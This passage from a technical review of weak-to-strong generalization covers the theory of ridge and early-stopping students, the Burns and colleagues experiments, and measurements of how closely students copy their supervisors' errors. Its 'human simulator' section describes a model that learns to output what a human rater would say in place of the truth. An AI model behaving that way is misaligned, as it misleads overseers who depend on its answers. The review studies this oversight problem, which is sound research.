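The cross term averages to zero when the noise is unrelated to the target, so it didn't appear in the shrinkage formula. With an omitted feature, *e* = −*f*, and the cross term cancels the other terms, so the gain is zero. At *f* = 1 and *t* = 0.8, leaving out the cross term would give a gain of 0.32. If the supervisor's coefficient is 0.5 instead, the other terms add up to 0.05 and the cross term is −0.16, so the gain is −0.11. Li and Cai warn that dropping the cross term under ridge regression can reverse the sign of the gain.

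When the factor *t* is the same for all features, a simpler form is useful:

gain = 2(1 − *t*)⟨*w*, *e*⟩ − (1 − *t*)²‖*w*‖².

Uniform shrinkage can therefore help only if ⟨*w*, *e*⟩ is positive, meaning that the supervisor's predictions are on average too large in the directions it predicts. If the supervisor is already the best fit in its own linear class, ⟨*w*, *e*⟩ = 0, so its student can gain only by shrinking some directions more than others.

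### A limit on the norm

Suppose two uncorrelated features each have variance 1. The target's weights are (1, 0) and the supervisor's are (1, 1), so the weak error is 1. The developer limits the student to weight vectors of length at most 1. The student learns the permitted weights closest to (1, 1), which are (0.71, 0.71). Its error is 0.59, the misfit is 0.17 and the gain is 0.41.

The labels are realizable in the full linear class but not in the class the student searches, because (1, 1) has length 1.41. The gain exceeds the misfit, as it did with the bounded diagonal earlier.

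The misfit theorem applies here because the limited class contains the target. If the target were (1, 1), the student and the misfit would not change, but the gain would be −0.17.

A ridge penalty of κ = 0.41 produces the same student, since it multiplies both weights by 1/1.41. But a fixed penalty doesn't correspond to a fixed limit. With a supervisor at (3, 3), the same penalty gives (2.12, 2.12), which has length 3. The size of the class that a penalized student searches therefore depends on the labels, so one must check for each supervisor that the class contains the target.

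### A supervisor with too little regularization

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) determines when a ridge student beats a ridge supervisor that uses the same features. The *d* features are uncorrelated Gaussians of equal variance, and the target's weights are random. The supervisor trains on *m* true labels with noise variance σ², and the student on *n* noiseless weak labels. The theorems hold in the limit where *d*, *m* and *n* grow in proportion.

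When the target has variance 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is σ²*d*/*m*. If the supervisor's penalty is at least this large, no student penalty gives a gain. This follows from the uniform-shrinkage formula, because ⟨*w*, *e*⟩ is zero on average at the best penalty and negative above it.

If the supervisor's penalty is too small and *n* > *d*, every student penalty below some threshold gives a gain. For example, with 500 features, 2,000 true labels, σ² = 1 and no penalty, the supervisor has an error of 0.33. With unlimited weak labels, the best student multiplies the supervisor's weights by 0.75, which lowers the error to 0.25. This removes most of the error caused by the missing penalty, but a supervisor trained with the best penalty would do slightly better, with an error of 0.24.

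When *n* < *d*, the student also loses part of the target because it has too few labels, which makes a gain harder to get. With 416 weak labels, 500 features and a supervisor trained without a penalty, Moniri and Hassani's error formula predicts a gain only if the weak error exceeds about 0.54. When *n* < *d*, very small and very large student penalties both fail to give a gain unless the supervisor is worse than predicting zero.

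### Penalties that carry information about the target

In a second theorem, Moniri and Hassani give the student a penalty that is almost zero along one chosen direction in weight space and uniform across the others. They treat this direction as something the student learned in pretraining, and measure its alignment with the target by the cosine of the angle between the two. This student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty.

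For the same 500 features and 2,000 true labels, the best-tuned supervisor has an error of 0.236. Evaluating the theorem with unlimited weak labels and the best student penalty gives:

| Alignment with the target | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0 |
| 0.68 | 0.222 | 0.014 |
| 0.89 | 0.168 | 0.068 |
| 0.98 | 0.089 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.180 |

The gain is small unless the direction is close to the target's. The theorem takes the direction as given, so it doesn't show whether pretraining would find one that close.

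A penalty of this kind can even restore an omitted feature. The essay grader that ignores grammar produces labels 2*z*₁ when the true grade is 2*z*₁ + *z*₂. If the penalty leaves the direction (2, 1) free and rules out all others, the student learns (1.6, 0.8). Its error is 0.2, while the supervisor's is 1. The weight on grammar comes from the penalty, since the labels contain no information about it. The rule that shrinkage can't repair omission therefore applies only to penalties that treat each feature separately.

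The starting point of training can supply the same kind of information. If a student begins at coefficient *p* instead of zero, early stopping leaves it at *p* + *t*(*b* − *p*), where *b* is the supervisor's coefficient. With *b* = 0 and a pretrained *p* equal to the target's *f*, the student's error is *t*²*f*², which is below the supervisor's *f*² until training fully erases the feature. Moniri and Hassani prove a similar nonlinear result for two-layer networks. After one gradient step on weak labels, a pretrained student learns an easy feature from its supervisor and retains a hard one that the supervisor never learned. The theorem describes which features the weights align with but doesn't bound the student's error.

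### Early stopping in random feature networks

The supervisors in this discussion of shrinkage have so far been noisy or badly tuned. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, instead study a supervisor that has unlimited noiseless true labels and fits them as well as its features allow. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only the second. The supervisor has *M* units and the student has infinitely many, drawn from the same distribution.

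In the linear version, each unit computes a random combination of the inputs. An infinitely wide student can express every linear function of the inputs, including the supervisor's, so the weak labels are exactly realizable. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative values, the student can approximate the supervisor's function as closely as desired. In both versions, a student that trains for long enough learns all its supervisor's mistakes, so it gains nothing without early stopping.

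The linear case is simple enough to work out. Let the target be *x*₁, an input with variance 1, and add a million irrelevant inputs with variance 0.0005 each. Give the supervisor 2,000 units. Every unit mixes all the inputs, so the supervisor can't put weight on *x*₁ without also putting small random weights on the irrelevant inputs. If its weight on *x*₁ is *a*, the irrelevant inputs add about 0.25*a*² to its error, which makes

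weak error ≈ (1 − *a*)² + 0.25*a*².

The best choice is *a* = 0.8. The weak error is then 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from the shortfall on *x*₁ and 0.16 from the irrelevant inputs.

The student learns the weight on *x*₁ two thousand times faster than the others because of the difference in variance:

| Training time *T* | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
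| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

At *T* = 10, the student has almost all of the supervisor's weight on *x*₁ and almost none of the supervisor's random weights. It can't recover the missing 0.2 on *x*₁, which behaves like an omission, so an error of 0.2² = 0.04 remains. This is the square of the weak error, and the same calculation gives the square whatever numbers are used.

Medvedev and colleagues prove versions of this result. In one linear setting, the student error is at most 100 times the square of the weak error, with probability at least 0.99. This bound guarantees a gain only when the weak error is below 0.01, but in their linear simulations the student error was close to the square of the weak error, without the factor of 100. For ReLU networks and polynomial targets, they prove that the ratio of student error to weak error goes to zero as the supervisor grows. They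 also derive a student error of roughly the weak error to the power 1.49, assuming the features behave like Gaussian variables. In their ReLU simulations, the exponent appeared to be larger, about 1.85.

### A lower bound on the student's error

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that a student of this kind can't do much better than the square. They use the fact that, when gradient descent starts from zero weights, scaling the student's outputs down would not improve its fit to the weak labels at any stopping time. This implies ⟨*s*, *w*⟩ ≥ ‖*s*‖², so the student lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to *w*. Similarly, a supervisor that fits the target as well as its features allow lies on the surface of the ball whose diameter runs from zero to *g*.

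Let the target have variance 1 and let *W* be the weak error. Then ‖*w*‖² = 1 − *W*, and the center of the student's ball, *w*/2, is at distance ½√(1 + 3*W*) from the target. Subtracting the ball's radius, ½√(1 − *W*), gives the shortest possible distance from student to target, so

student error ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3*W*) − √(1 − *W*))² ≥ ¾*W*².

For *W* = 0.2 the bound is 0.034, just below the 0.04 in the example. For *W* = 0.9 it is 0.65, so a supervisor that is barely better than predicting zero can't produce a good student. Medvedev and colleagues prove that training a chain of students, each on the previous one's labels, doesn't avoid the problem, since every student in the chain has an error of at least ¼*W*².

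The bound holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. It does not hold for a student that starts from a pretrained last layer, since that student may start out better than its supervisor. It also requires that scaling down the supervisor's outputs would not bring them closer to the target. Noisy supervisors can violate this condition. For example, if the target's coefficient is 1 and the supervisor's is 1.5, a student with a shrinkage factor of two thirds has no error.

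In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that the error of ReLU students can reach the square of the weak error, up to a constant factor, when the target consists of polynomial components of a single degree. Their formulas closely match simulations, but they are approximations that become exact only under an unproved assumption about ReLU features. If the target also has a small component of higher degree, the student needs more time to learn it and learns more of the supervisor's mistakes in the process. In one of their examples, with degrees two and four, the best possible student error is the weak error to the power 5/3. In another, the supervisor is too small to learn the higher-degree component, and no stopping time improves on the supervisor's error by more than a constant factor. Oliveira and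 Paquette draw the same distinction between noise, which the student can suppress, and what the supervisor could not represent, which the student can't recover.

### Error rates under ridge regression

A gain can also affect how fast errors fall as the supervisor's training set grows. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this for a supervisor trained on *m* noisy true labels and a student trained on the supervisor's outputs. Each model has its own finite set of random features and ridge penalty. The weak labels are therefore not always realizable, and the student can lose part of them because it has too few features as well as because of the penalty. The feature variances and the target's coefficients both fall as powers of their index.

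Wu and colleagues show that the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's only if the number of directions the student effectively fits grows more slowly with *m* than the number the supervisor effectively fits. If noise dominates the supervisor's error, some choice of student penalty, features and labels always gives the student a faster rate. They also find some cases where the student has a faster rate when the supervisor's error comes mainly from missing part of the target.

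Suppose the feature variances fall as 1/*i*² and the target's squared coefficients as 1/*i*³. An almost unpenalized supervisor with plenty of features fits so much noise that its error doesn't fall as *m*, the number of true labels it trains on, grows. A well-chosen student's error falls as *m*<sup>−2/3</sup>, so giving the supervisor a thousand times as many labels reduces the student's error a hundredfold. No method can guarantee a faster rate from *m* noisy true labels under these conditions.

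This result is consistent with the lower bound of Medvedev and colleagues, under which the student error can vanish only if the weak error does, because their supervisor fits the target as well as its features allow. The supervisor here overfits its training noise, and shrinking its outputs would improve them. Wu and colleagues prove that no student improves on the supervisor's rate when the supervisor has the best penalty and enough features. This agrees with Moniri and Hassani's result for an ordinary ridge student, though a result about rates doesn't rule out a constant-factor gain. Ildiz and colleagues' negative result on rates concerned ridgeless students.

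The rates come from an approximate formula for the student's error. Wu and colleagues bound the difference between this formula and the real error, but when the student's error is very small, the bound can be larger than the error. They conjecture a tighter bound.

### Choosing the penalty without true labels

These gains depend on a penalty or stopping time, and there are no true labels for choosing it. The usual method is to try several penalties and keep the one that best predicts held-out labels, but this fails if the held-out labels are also weak. When the weak labels are noiseless and realizable and *n* ≥ *d*, an unpenalized student predicts the held-out weak labels perfectly, so this method selects an exact copy of the weak model.

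Knowing that the target is realizable doesn't help as much as it did for projection students, whose gain then equals the misfit. For any student,

gain = ‖*w*‖² − ‖*s*‖² − 2⟨*g*, *w* − *s*⟩.

In this identity, which Li and Cai use, only the last term depends on the target. A shrinking student removes a part *w* − *s* that lies inside *S*, which also contains the target. Suppose the supervisor's coefficient is 1 and the student's is 0.8. The gain is 0.08 if the target's coefficient is 0.7, and −0.04 if it is 1. Both targets are realizable, and the unlabeled inputs and weak labels are the same in both cases.

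The objection is weaker if the developer knows what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. For a supervisor with too little regularization and *n* > *d*, Moniri and Hassani's theorem permits any sufficiently small penalty, so the developer doesn't need to find the best one. In the random feature setting, Oliveira and Paquette show that a range of stopping times gives a large improvement for every target that the supervisor has the capacity to learn. But both results depend on an assumption about the supervisor that the developer can't confirm from weak labels alone. If the supervisor is already over-regularized, even a small uniform penalty makes the student worse.

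A modest number of true labels can be enough to determine the sign of a gain, because the only unknown is a single average, ⟨*g*, *w* − *s*⟩. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 true labels were enough to get the sign of every gain right with 90% probability when all the comparisons depended on the same average, whether there were 2 comparisons or 256. When the averages were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256. Similar penalties applied to one supervisor's labels give nearly the same *w* − *s*, so comparing them should be closer to the shared-average case, although the exact numbers depend on the noise and the size of the gains.

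A developer with these labels could often use them to retune the supervisor instead. In the 500-feature example, this gives a slightly lower error than the best student. Retuning isn't possible when the supervisor is a person or a model that the developer can't retrain, but the developer can still use the labels to choose the student's penalty.

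## Experiments in which the weak labels were made easy to reproduce

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran three tests on GPT-4-family models in which they controlled how easily the student could imitate its supervisor. The results are early and rather small, filling only a few pages of an appendix. The first test is still the closest experimental match to the theorems, because the supervisor's function lies in the student's linear class by construction.

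### Linear probes with nested features

The first test used SciQ, a dataset of science questions with candidate answers to be judged correct or incorrect. A mid-sized GPT-4-family model converted each example into *d* features, which stayed frozen. Burns and colleagues then trained linear classifiers that each used only the first *k* features, so a larger classifier used all the features of a smaller one. The order of features inside a network has no meaning, so a weaker classifier lacks an arbitrary part of the representation. This may be quite unlike what a small language model lacks.

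The weak classifiers trained on 10,000 examples with true labels and then produced hard labels for another 13,000. The students, which had more features, trained on those hard labels by logistic regression and did not substantially outperform their supervisors. On test inputs, the students agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, but not always.

High agreement shows that the students copied mistakes, because a student that repeated none of its supervisor's mistakes could agree with it only where the supervisor was right. For example, if a supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 95%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of inputs, or three quarters of those mistakes.

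Burns and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to finite data and a light penalty on the weights. Finite data matter more here than in least squares, where *d* noiseless numerical labels determine the supervisor's weights. A hard label gives only the side of the supervisor's decision boundary on which an input falls. Many slightly different boundaries separate the same 13,000 labels perfectly, and the student learns one of them. The share of new inputs on which it differs from the supervisor shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*n* but doesn't reach zero at any finite *n*. The penalty was the default of a standard software library, which adds half the sum of squared weights to the total loss over all examples. With 13,000 examples, that is 1/26,000 of the sum per example.

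So the student was not an exact copy, and the theory allows a gain in such cases. One reason no gain appeared may be that these supervisors err largely by omitting features, which an ordinary penalty can't correct. Training on 10,000 examples must also have left some noise in the supervisors' weights, and a well-chosen penalty could have reduced it.

The experiment used one dataset, one penalty and one number of weak labels. It supports the prediction that a nearly exact fit brings almost no gain, but it doesn't test whether a tuned penalty or fewer labels would restore a gain. Burns and colleagues tried heavier weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates in their main finetuning setup and found no significant improvement. But they note that students in that setup were bad at imitating weak labels, and that regularization could matter more where the student fits them well.

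There is some evidence from larger models that the number of labels matters. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually reduced the student's advantage over its teacher towards zero. Extra labels could have this effect by letting the student imitate its teacher more closely, but the study doesn't give a mechanism.

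### Random errors at the same accuracy

For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped a random subset of the true labels, enough to match each weak classifier's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

No function of the student's features can predict a random flip, so in the geometry of the earlier theorems the flip lies entirely outside the strong class *S*, like neat handwriting in the essay-grading example. If the two classes are +1 and −1 and each label flips with probability *p*, the average label at an input whose true class is *y* is (1 − *p*)*y* − *py* = (1 − 2*p*)*y*. With unlimited labels, a least-squares student therefore learns 1 − 2*p* times the function it would have learned from true labels. If *p* is below one half, it predicts the same classes.

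With a limited number of labels, some of the noise remains. If 30% of labels are flipped, the average label is 0.4*y*, with variance 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Scaling the labels up to average *y* multiplies this variance by 1/0.4², to 5.25. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, 13,000 such labels add an error of about 0.04 if the student has 100 Gaussian features and about 0.44 if it has 1,000. Burns and colleagues accordingly say that the student should recover good performance "with enough data".

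In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by adding different amounts of random noise to the 300-feature supervisor's labels. A student with all the features recovered close to the supervisor's original accuracy. It removed the added noise, which lay outside *S*, but kept the supervisor's own mistakes because they were within *S*.

Whether this counts as weak-to-strong generalization depends on whether we treat the noisy labels or the original classifier as the supervisor. Suppose the 300-feature classifier is 80% accurate and a fifth of its labels are flipped at random. The noisy labels are then correct 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so a student that returns to 80% gains 12 points over its training labels. If the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR is 55% measured from the noisy labels and zero measured from the original classifier.

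### Six kinds of error at equal accuracy

The second test went beyond linear probes and beyond SciQ. For each of several datasets, Burns and colleagues compared the weak model's labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate. They made each artificial set by flipping true labels on a chosen group of examples:

- a random group
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
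- the examples on which that model was most confidently correct

The students' PGR varied widely between the six sets. Averaging the labels in a simple linear model shows how large such differences can be. In this model, the true class is the sign of a Gaussian feature *u* with variance 1, and the student fits hard labels by least squares with unlimited data. All the labels below are 75% accurate.

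| Where the labels are wrong | Student's weight on *u* | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0.40 | 100% |
| Inputs with *u* closest to zero | 0.72 | 100% |
| Inputs with *u* furthest from zero | −0.03 | 0% |
| Longest inputs, with length unrelated to *u* | 0.40 | 100% |
| Where another linear score *w* has the wrong sign | 0.56 | 75% |

When the wrong labels are on the clearest cases, the student learns a negative weight, the opposite of the truth, because inputs far from zero have the most influence on the fit. The sign would be the same with logistic regression. The weight becomes positive again if fewer than about 24% of the labels are wrong. In the last row, the labels come from a realizable score and the student copies them, as in the earlier calculation for hard labels.

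The row for long inputs differs from the experimental result. A linear student with separate features for the answer and for length cannot express the rule "give the true answer, unless the prompt is long, in which case reverse it", so it ignores the reversals. A network, however, can combine the two features into one. Burns and colleagues' students did learn length-based errors, and much faster than they learned the weak model's errors. So whether a pattern of errors is linear in a network's original features does not determine how easily the network learns it during finetuning.

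The researchers also tracked agreement between student and labels during training on three datasets. With labels from the weak model, students often improved at the task before they began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students began to learn them much sooner. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout, because they learned the correct part of the labels without learning the flips. Theorems on early stopping predict that a student will improve first and learn a weak model's errors later if the true answers depend on features it learns quickly and the errors depend on features it learns slowly. The test did not measure the features, so it doesn't confirm that explanation.

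Li and Cai made a related comparison in a simulation with linear students. The rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when supervisors' errors pointed in no particular direction and 0.34 when the errors were structured. They leave open whether this happens in practice. The test by Burns and colleagues suggests it can with real language models, but five of its six error patterns were artificial. Burns and colleagues remark that it is trivial to choose errors that generalize well, such as random noise, and that the errors that matter for alignment are the ones people make.

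### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the third test, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels as easy as possible to copy by adding a sentence with the weak model's verdict, correct or incorrect, to every prompt. With plain finetuning, the average PGR across tasks was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

This is as close to zero gain as one could expect to measure. Realizability alone would not guarantee it, since a student with few labels or early stopping can differ from a supervisor that it could in principle copy. Here, however, the student needs only one feature to copy the supervisor. The earlier student trained on a single input with features (1, 1) and learned the weights (2, 2) instead of the supervisor's (3, 1). If it also has a third feature equal to the supervisor's answer, which is 4 on that input, the smallest-norm fit puts most of its weight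 on this feature, and the function it computes has weights (2.89, 1.11) on the original two. After one label, the misfit over the population is 0.02 instead of 2. Early stopping does not prevent the copying either, because gradient descent learns a prominent feature first, and this one contains all of the supervisor's mistakes.

The added sentence gave only the class the supervisor predicted. In the main language experiments, students trained on the supervisor's probabilities. If they did here too, they still had to learn how confident the supervisor was, but that doesn't affect accuracy.

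The test shows what happens when the student is given the supervisor's answer both in training and at test time. Removing the sentence that contains the answer at test time would show whether the student had also learned the task, because a student that had only learned to repeat the answer would then do badly.

### Why a confidence loss might help

Burns and colleagues repeated the third test with their auxiliary confidence loss. If *s* is the student's probability for one class, *w* the supervisor's and ŝ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, the loss on each input is

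(1 − α) × CE(*s*, *w*) + α × CE(*s*, ŝ),

where CE is the cross-entropy of *s* with the second argument as the label. This equals the cross-entropy with a single blended label, (1 − α)*w* + αŝ. The weight α rises from zero to its final value over the first fifth of training. That value is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3. Plain cross-entropy pulls the student up towards 0.9. With α = 0.75 and rounding at one half, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training pushes the student slightly further from its supervisor and sustains the disagreement. Copying the supervisor would give a lower loss, but the gradient treats the student's rounded prediction ŝ as fixed, so it does not push the student in that direction.

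When α is above one half, the blended label always falls on the same side of one half as the student's own prediction. Any assignment of classes that the student can express confidently enough can therefore persist, including the correct one. What the student learns with the confidence loss thus depends on its predictions at the time α becomes large, whereas with plain cross-entropy a student with realizable labels must eventually copy its supervisor.

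The confidence loss could help on ordinary tasks, where a strong model often learns the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. In the main language experiments, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain finetuning.

The loss also builds in the knowledge that the two classes are equally common, which the weak labels may not reflect. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounds to 1, instead of fixing it at one half. This balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped considerably in a few.

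When the supervisor's answer was in the prompt, the confidence loss gave an average PGR of 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Burns and colleagues report non-trivial generalization on several tasks, but the variation is too large to distinguish the average from zero. The PGR may be low because the student learns to repeat the stated answer while α is still small. The student's own predictions would then match the supervisor's, and the confidence loss would reinforce them.

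### Later tests

A limited search found no published replication of any of the three tests. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), which extends the approach to sequences of actions, repeats the concern that students will imitate errors that are easy to learn, but does not investigate it, citing the lack of a suitable dataset.

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, ran a similarly structured experiment for a different purpose. They used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small language model, to supervise Llama 3 8B. The trained student then relabeled its training inputs, and the team trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B on the new labels. Because the two students have the same architecture, some setting of the second student's weights reproduces the first student exactly. After two rounds of relabeling, performance had not consistently improved.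 This agrees with the account of realizable labels, but the team did not report how closely each copy matched its predecessor.

They also tested the confidence loss on the original weak labels. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the evidence for an average benefit was weak (p = 0.135 and 0.079 in two statistical tests). Yao and colleagues found a slight improvement for GPT-2 students on one preference dataset, with α set to 0.2. Neither experiment made the supervisor easier to imitate, so neither helps explain why the loss failed in the third test.

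*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used existing models instead of constructed supervisors. For 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, it measured how similar the supervisor and student were before weak-to-strong training and tested whether this similarity predicted the student's improvement. According to Li and Cai, the gains depended on how well the two models complemented each other as well as on accuracy. This comparison isolates imitation less cleanly than an added sentence does, because pairs of models differ in many other ways.

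The recent experiment most similar to the third test is by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Unlike a weak label, the character's opinion therefore carried no information about the answer. They tried to identify the correct solution using methods that need no labels or only labels for an easier task. Some of these methods fit a linear probe to the model's frozen activations.

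The added opinion reduced the methods' accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a frozen network carries a stated answer through to features that a linear layer can use, which copying from the prompt would require. It is not evidence about PGR, because none of the students trained on weak labels. Canavan and colleagues found that combining several probes, or mixing the two kinds of method, only partly reduced the damage from misleading features.

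## Measurements of how closely trained students copy their supervisors

Ordinary weak-to-strong training isn't designed to ensure that the student can copy its supervisor. One way to measure how closely it does is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the student and supervisor predict the same class. Burns and colleagues measured agreement in their main experiments and found that, with plain finetuning, it was high on the language tasks, chess puzzles and preference data for every model size. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have repeated some of its mistakes.

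With two classes, the student's accuracy, the supervisor's accuracy and their rate of agreement determine how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 inputs, the student is right on 75, and they agree on 85. On the other 15, the student either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. Because the student is right on 5 more inputs than the supervisor, it must have made 10 corrections and 5 new mistakes. It has therefore repeated 20 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

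Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on inputs that the supervisor got wrong. This surprised them, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels and they did not stop training early. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data are limited. Earlier research on distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, had also found that the learning network often fails to match the other's predictions even when it has the capacity to.

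On a two-class task, however, disagreeing with a wrong label is the same as being right, so the result means larger students were more accurate on the inputs their supervisors got wrong. We can't tell from it whether they were unable to learn the mistakes or would have learned them from more labels. Agreement on a mistake doesn't prove copying either, since two models can independently get the same difficult question wrong.

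Accuracy during training suggests that some students would have copied more if training had continued. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. The student can't have been memorizing repeated examples, so it was probably learning its supervisor's general pattern of errors. Stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference data. Using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop achieved only about a third of that improvement on the language tasks.

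The confidence loss made students agree with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with its supervisor.

### The human simulator

The finding that larger students copy fewer errors is only limited reassurance, because people may be easier for future models to imitate than small language models were for these students. Burns and colleagues relate this concern to the "human simulator", a model that outputs what a person would say instead of its own best prediction. They attribute the idea to a 2022 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers.

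Suppose a linear student can compute either the truth or a human rater's verdict from the same features, using different weights, so that both the target and the weak labels are realizable. If the rater is right on 90% of inputs, the weights that compute the truth disagree with 10% of the labels, while those that compute the verdict fit them all. With enough labels and no regularization penalty, training finds the weights that compute the verdict, and the gain is zero even though the student could have expressed the truth.

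Removing the rater's mistakes from the training data may not solve the problem. If the developer keeps only easy inputs, on which the rater is always right, both readouts fit every label. Which one the student learns may then depend on something unrelated to truth, such as which has smaller weights. On harder inputs, where the two readouts differ, the student may still give the rater's wrong answer.

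### Misfit in regression experiments

Charikar and colleagues measured misfit directly, using strong models with frozen features and a trainable linear layer. In their synthetic tasks, the true answers were linear functions of the 16 outputs of a random neural network. The strong model had eight layers and the weak model had two, and both were pretrained on related tasks. In another version, both models were copies of that random network with random changes to their weights, and the changes were larger in the weak model.

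Each student had 2,000 weak labels and only 16 features, so it could get close to the projection. This helps explain why the gain nearly equaled the misfit. The gain and misfit also matched when the researchers added a nonlinear function after the linear layer, although the theorem doesn't cover that case because the student's class is no longer convex.

In another experiment, the researchers cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one, and training it on the smaller network's labels made it less accurate than its supervisor. The misfit matched this shortfall in accuracy. A student's size therefore isn't enough to predict whether a given misfit will bring a gain or a loss.

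The gain also largely followed the misfit on two text datasets. On the first, the models graded essays by English learners, with separate scores for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary. The strong model was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and the supervisors were mostly smaller versions of it. On the second, the models predicted the ratings that accompanied French reviews of public services, and the strong model had 335 million parameters.

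For molecules, the strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecular structures, and the supervisors were two-layer networks with little pretraining. Charikar and colleagues report that misfit accurately described the gain here too. But in their tables, the student error exceeds the weak error minus the misfit, which Theorem 1 gives as an upper bound. The figures below are averages over three ways of splitting the data:

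| Dataset | Supervisor's hidden size | Weak error − misfit | Student error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.17 |
| Lipop | 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.04 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.888 | 1.391 | 2.28 |
| ESOL | 24 | 0.490 | 1.634 | 1.14 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.159 | 4.997 | 5.16 |
| FreeSolv | 64 | 2.906 | 3.840 | 0.93 |

On Lipop, a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the supervisor with hidden size 96 produced the best student. That student's error was still about a fifth higher than the bound. On ESOL, the bound was negative for four of the eight supervisors.

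The projection formulas show where the excess comes from. Let δ be the difference between the trained student and the exact projection P*w*. Then

excess = 2⟨Q*w*, Q*g*⟩ + 2‖δ‖² + 2⟨δ, P*w* − P*g*⟩.

The first term is positive when the labels contain correct information that the student can't express. The second comes from the error caused by having too few labels, which is doubled because it increases both the student error and the misfit. The last term averages out if the student's sampling error is unrelated to the supervisor's mistakes.

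Too few labels may explain much of the excess on ESOL and FreeSolv. These datasets contain only about 1,100 and 640 molecules, while the strong model has 768 features. Lipop has about 4,200 molecules, and its excess is much smaller relative to the student error.

A negative bound also means the misfit is larger than the weak error, so those students were far from copying their supervisors. However, part of the misfit was probably sampling error, which brings no gain.

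Charikar and colleagues used these numbers to test their rule, which chooses the student with the smallest difference between weak error and misfit. It selected the best student on Lipop and ESOL but only the fourth best of eight on FreeSolv. The rule has limited practical value because measuring the weak error requires true labels, and a developer who has them can measure each student's error directly.

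### Similarity before training

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared existing models by pairing four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. It measured each pair's similarity on validation data before training the student.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this. Their measure is

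similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate on a two-class task would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their predicted classes.

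Students improved more when they started out less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between initial similarity and improvement. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and untrained student, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation.

Improvement here is measured from the student's own accuracy before training, not from the supervisor's accuracy. The untrained students averaged 75.1% accuracy, the supervisors 79.2% and the trained students 82.5%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have improved by 4.1 points with no gain over the supervisor.

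A second analysis gives a better picture of copying. The researchers trained the strong models on true labels and then looked at test inputs where only one of the two, the supervisor or this true-label model, was right:

| Inputs on which | Accuracy of an exact copy | Accuracy of the weakly trained student |
|---|---|---|
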